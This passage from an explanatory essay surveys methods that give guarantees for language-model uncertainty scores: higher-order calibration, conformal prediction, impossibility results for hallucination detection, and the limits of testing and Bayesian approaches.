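*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from two answers to any number, *k*. In its example, a model can't tell apart a large group of X-ray scans, and predicts a 50% chance that the bone in each one needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half the bones clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. With one doctor's opinion per scan, about half the opinions are yes in both cases, however many scans there are. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on about half the scans if all are ambiguous, and on none if all are clear.

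Their predictor outputs a mixture, which is a distribution over possible answer distributions. For the ambiguous scans, the mixture puts all its weight on 50%. For the clear ones, it puts half its weight on 0% and half on 100%. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among the inputs that receive a given mixture, the true answer distributions occur in the mixture's proportions.

Because the predicted and actual mixtures are the same, the expected conditional entropy equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of the inputs in the group. The mutual information likewise equals the average KL divergence between each input's true distribution and the group's average. This uncertainty guarantee requires no assumption about how the data arose.

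With finite *k*, the guarantee is approximate. For yes-or-no questions, having *k* opinions per input adds at most 1/√*k* to the error in the mixture, which is 0.71 for two opinions and 0.1 for a hundred, on a scale from 0 to 2. But two opinions are enough for a measure based on variance, because the average of *p\**(1 − *p\**) is half the rate at which two independent opinions disagree.

Developers can also add higher-order calibration to an existing model. They group inputs by the model's prediction, sample inputs from each group, collect *k* opinions on each sampled input, and use the observed mixture for the whole group. The paper's general bound implies that, with 100 opinions per input, about 14,600 inputs per group are enough to keep the additional sampling error below 0.1 with 95% probability, though fewer may be enough in practice.

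This kind of calibration also holds only on average. A predictor that gives every scan the same mixture can be perfectly higher-order calibrated, just as a constant forecast can be calibrated in the ordinary sense. Repeated answers can also be impossible to get, since a patient's health outcome happens only once. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest a larger model as one source, but the target is then that model's distribution, including its mistakes. The answers must also be independent. If the second doctor has seen the first doctor's opinion, the two will agree more often, and the method will count some of the ambiguity as ignorance.

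### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs only one known answer per question. It turns any score into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Choose a score that is meant to be high when an answer fits a question badly, such as minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
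2. Compute the score of the right answer for *n* questions that played no part in choosing the score.
3. Sort these scores and find the one in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of misses. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, it is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new question, return every possible answer whose score is no higher than that.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the 99 old questions and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The proof works for any model and any number of questions.

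The guarantee also holds for a useless score. If the score were a random number, each possible answer would enter the set about 90% of the time, whether or not it was right. A good score gives smaller sets, but the guarantee applies only to coverage, meaning how often the set contains the right answer. The proof doesn't connect the size of a set to mutual information or to the number of right answers.

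Overall coverage of 90% could consist of 98% on easy questions and 82% on hard ones, if the two are equally common. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns about this pattern in language models. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares two methods on questions about inventions and landmarks. Both reached the target overall, but only the method that adapts to the question came close to it within each category.

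Users would prefer a guarantee for the question in front of them. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, examine how much of this is possible without assumptions about the data. An exact guarantee for every input is useless when inputs almost never repeat, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof:

1. Take any input *x* and any answer *y*, even an absurd one. Imagine a second world that is identical except that, one time in a million, the data contain *x* with the answer *y*.
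2. In that world, *y* is almost certainly the right answer to *x*, so the set for *x* must include *y* at least 90% of the time.
3. A thousand training examples from the second world have less than a 0.1% chance of including the planted case. The method therefore behaves almost identically in both worlds and must include *y* almost as often in the original one.
4. The planted case can be made as rare as we like, so the method must include every answer to every input at least 90% of the time.

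A method could achieve the same guarantee by ignoring the data and returning all possible answers 90% of the time and none otherwise.

A developer can get a guarantee for each group of questions by choosing the groups in advance, such as medical and legal questions, and running the procedure separately in each. With 90% coverage, each group needs at least nine questions with known answers, because with fewer the set has to contain every possible answer. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) uses the average guarantee to bound the share of inputs that can have a high miss rate. For example, if the average miss rate is at most 10%, at most 20% of inputs can have a miss rate of 50% or more. The bound doesn't identify which inputs these are.

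The guarantee no longer applies if the new questions aren't exchangeable with the old ones, as when a system calibrated on trivia starts answering medical questions. Weighted versions can correct for some changes, but the developer has to know or estimate how the questions have changed.

### Learning only from correct examples

Correct text is easier to get than labelled errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a detector could learn from correct examples alone. The paper assumes a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, called a language. The detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each example, it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds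 if its guesses are always right after some point.

They prove that this is possible for a collection of languages if and only if an algorithm can identify the actual language from the same examples. Gold and Angluin had already shown that few collections allow such identification.

Suppose statements are whole numbers. In one world every number is true, and in the others only the numbers up to some limit are. The model produces every number. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly until it guesses that the model hallucinates, which it must do eventually because 1 could be the only true number. The adversary then does the same with 2, 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every number is true and the model never hallucinated, but the detector has guessed infinitely often that it did.

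Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the possible languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2 and so on. They appear to be mistaken in writing that no detector exists for this collection, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers given as examples eventually settles on the right number, which identifies the language. The theorem doesn't depend on this collection.

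Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the examples also include false statements labelled as false. The detector can treat the model as sound until the examples include a labelled falsehood that the model would produce. This result is weak because it doesn't limit how many examples the detector may need, or give an error rate after, say, a thousand labels. It also covers only whether the model ever hallucinates, not which answers are wrong.

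The negative result is stronger because it holds even with unlimited time, unlimited computation and error-free examples. It doesn't rule out a detector that works in a subject whose true statements have a simple enough structure. But a developer who trains a detector only on correct text is relying on such a structure and should be able to describe it.

### What each point in the model leaves out

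A score also can't recover information that the model's computation has discarded before the point where the score is measured. Liang and colleagues distinguish four such points. A language model's components add updates to a running list of numbers called the hidden state, the hidden state determines the token probabilities, and answers can then be grouped by meaning. Each step can lose information:

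- Adding up the updates hides which component contributed what.
- Converting the hidden state into token probabilities discards its overall size, as well as any constant added to all the raw numbers. Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10.
- Grouping by meaning discards the wording.

If two questions have the same distribution over meanings but different targets, a formula based on meanings can't be right about both, though one based on hidden states might be. Liang and colleagues give the example of a small Qwen model. Its sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong answer, even though its hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On a question of opinion, the model spread its token probabilities over many phrasings of the same view, so grouping by meaning removed variation that didn't matter.

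The ordering shows where recovery is impossible, but it doesn't provide a method for the other cases. A probe on hidden states can use more information than semantic entropy does, but it needs marked answers and can learn patterns that don't transfer. Even the component updates contain no information about which sister is older if the training data never mentioned it.

### Two attempts to start from a definition

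Bakman and colleagues start from KL(*p\**‖*p*) for each token. They bound it using the model's activations under a perfect prompt, and estimate the bound from three features of the model's behaviour.

The derivation depends on several assumptions that are hard to check. One is that a single prompt, chosen to work best on average, would bring the model close to *p\**. Bakman and colleagues support this with a theorem that some transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt, but the theorem doesn't show that the model in use can. The assumption is more plausible when the answer is in a supplied document than when the model has to remember it. They also assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations.

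An upper bound can also rank questions wrongly. A question with a bound of 5 could have an actual divergence of 0.1, while one with a bound of 3 has a divergence of 2. The theory guided the choice of what to measure, but its bound doesn't apply to the finished score, so the case for the score is mainly experimental. It improved on trained detectors that used the same number of labels by up to 13 points on the prediction-rejection ratio, and it transferred to new datasets better than one standard probe.

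*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) aims to define many existing scores in common terms. It treats the prompt, the model's output and a reader's interpretation as one long random text. The possible texts form a tree, and each branch has a probability. A filter selects the part of the tree to measure, and an objective specifies which results count as the same, such as "Edinburgh" and "Edinborough".

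Suppose a user who wants to know the capital of Scotland is equally likely to type a full question or just "capital scotland". The model answers Edinburgh 90% of the time after the full question and 70% of the time after the short one, and otherwise answers Glasgow. The entropy of the answer is 0.33 for the full question, 0.61 for the short one and 0.50 if the wording is unknown. All three figures are correct, so a paper that reports "the entropy" has to specify which one.

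The framework assumes that people write prompts and interpretations from left to right, as a language model does, although Herbold and Lemmerich acknowledge that people revise their text. They also drop the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which they consider often unclear and irrelevant to many applications. The framework makes definitions precise, but none of its assumptions connects an entropy to the truth of an answer.

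### What a transfer condition could look like

The table compares the approaches that come with a guarantee:

| Approach | Target | Information required | Scope of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction | Squared gap between *p* and *p\** | Two independent answers per question | Average over similar questions |
| Higher-order calibration | Aleatoric and epistemic terms | *k* independent answers per question | Average over questions with the same prediction |
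| Conformal prediction | A set containing the right answer | One right answer per question | Average over exchangeable questions |
| Detection with labelled errors | Whether a model ever hallucinates | True and false statements, labelled | Unlimited examples |
| Feature gaps | KL(*p\**‖*p*) | A perfect prompt | Upper bound, not the finished score |

None of these guarantees extends to a new kind of question without a further assumption. One possible assumption is that the score's distributions among right answers and among wrong answers stay the same, and only the error rate changes. A developer could then estimate the new error rate without marking any new answers. Suppose a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones on an old task, and 57% of all answers on a new one. If the new error rate is *e*, then 0.7*e* + 0.2(1 − *e*) = 0.57, so *e* is 74%.

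This calculation would fail if the new task had more questions with several right answers, because the detector might then flag more of the right answers. A developer can't rule that out from the flags alone, but could test for it by marking a small sample of answers as right or wrong.

### Whether testing is enough

Many developers would say they don't need a theory, because they can test a score directly. Suppose they check a random sample of 1,000 answers accepted using the score and find 30 errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, then gives 95% confidence that the true error rate among accepted answers is below 6.9%. This holds regardless of what the score measures or why it works. They can repeat the test for each new task, and they would need data to check a theory's assumptions anyway.

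This is a good argument for a system that keeps answering similar questions. But the inequality assumes that the sample represents the questions the system will face, which is no longer true once users start asking about something else. Showing that errors are rare also takes a large sample. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 marked answers with no errors. And people often want an uncertainty score because nobody can mark the answers yet.

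Ordinary tests, however large, can't reveal some properties of a score. As Dai and colleagues point out, one observed outcome per input doesn't reveal the underlying probabilities. Two opinions on each of a modest number of X-ray scans can show whether a score separates ambiguity from ignorance, which a million scans with one opinion each can't. Researchers needed a theoretical argument to know which data to collect. Theory can also suggest when to test again. For example, the work on semantic calibration gave a reason to expect that preference training and reasoning could break that calibration.

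### Whether only Bayesian methods deserve trust

A Bayesian could object that scores without a posterior have no clear meaning. Only a posterior determines how much a forecast should change with new evidence, as the example of the new coin and the tested one showed. On this view, we should trust such a score only as far as it approximates a Bayesian quantity. Theorems also show that the posterior typically concentrates on the true process as data accumulate, if that process is among the hypotheses.

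Ahdritz and colleagues reply that it is often very difficult or impossible to test whether the truth is among the hypotheses, or to do the inference for a flexible model. If either condition fails, it isn't clear what the resulting uncertainty estimates mean. Johnson and colleagues give an example in which a Gaussian process with an unsuitable prior, trained on a large dataset, became confident in a curve that missed part of the pattern. A pair predictor also missed that part, but its uncertainty estimate matched its error.

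Pair prediction has assumptions too, since the two answers must be independent and the new questions must resemble the old ones. These assumptions are about data collection, and they are usually easier to check than the Bayesian assumption that a prior over billions of parameters includes the truth. The decision-theoretic definition of uncertainty as expected loss favours neither approach, because it applies to any beliefs, whatever their source. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) likewise treats coverage as a standard in its own right, based on exchangeability.

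Bayesian theory is the better guide to what a score should estimate, but a Bayesian model should have to pass the same checks as any other. One check is to compare how often two outcomes match with how often the model predicts they will. The earlier forecaster believed that a coin lands heads either 99% or 1% of the time, and so would expect the first two tosses to match 98% of the time. If the coins actually land heads 60% of the time, the two tosses match only 52% of the time.
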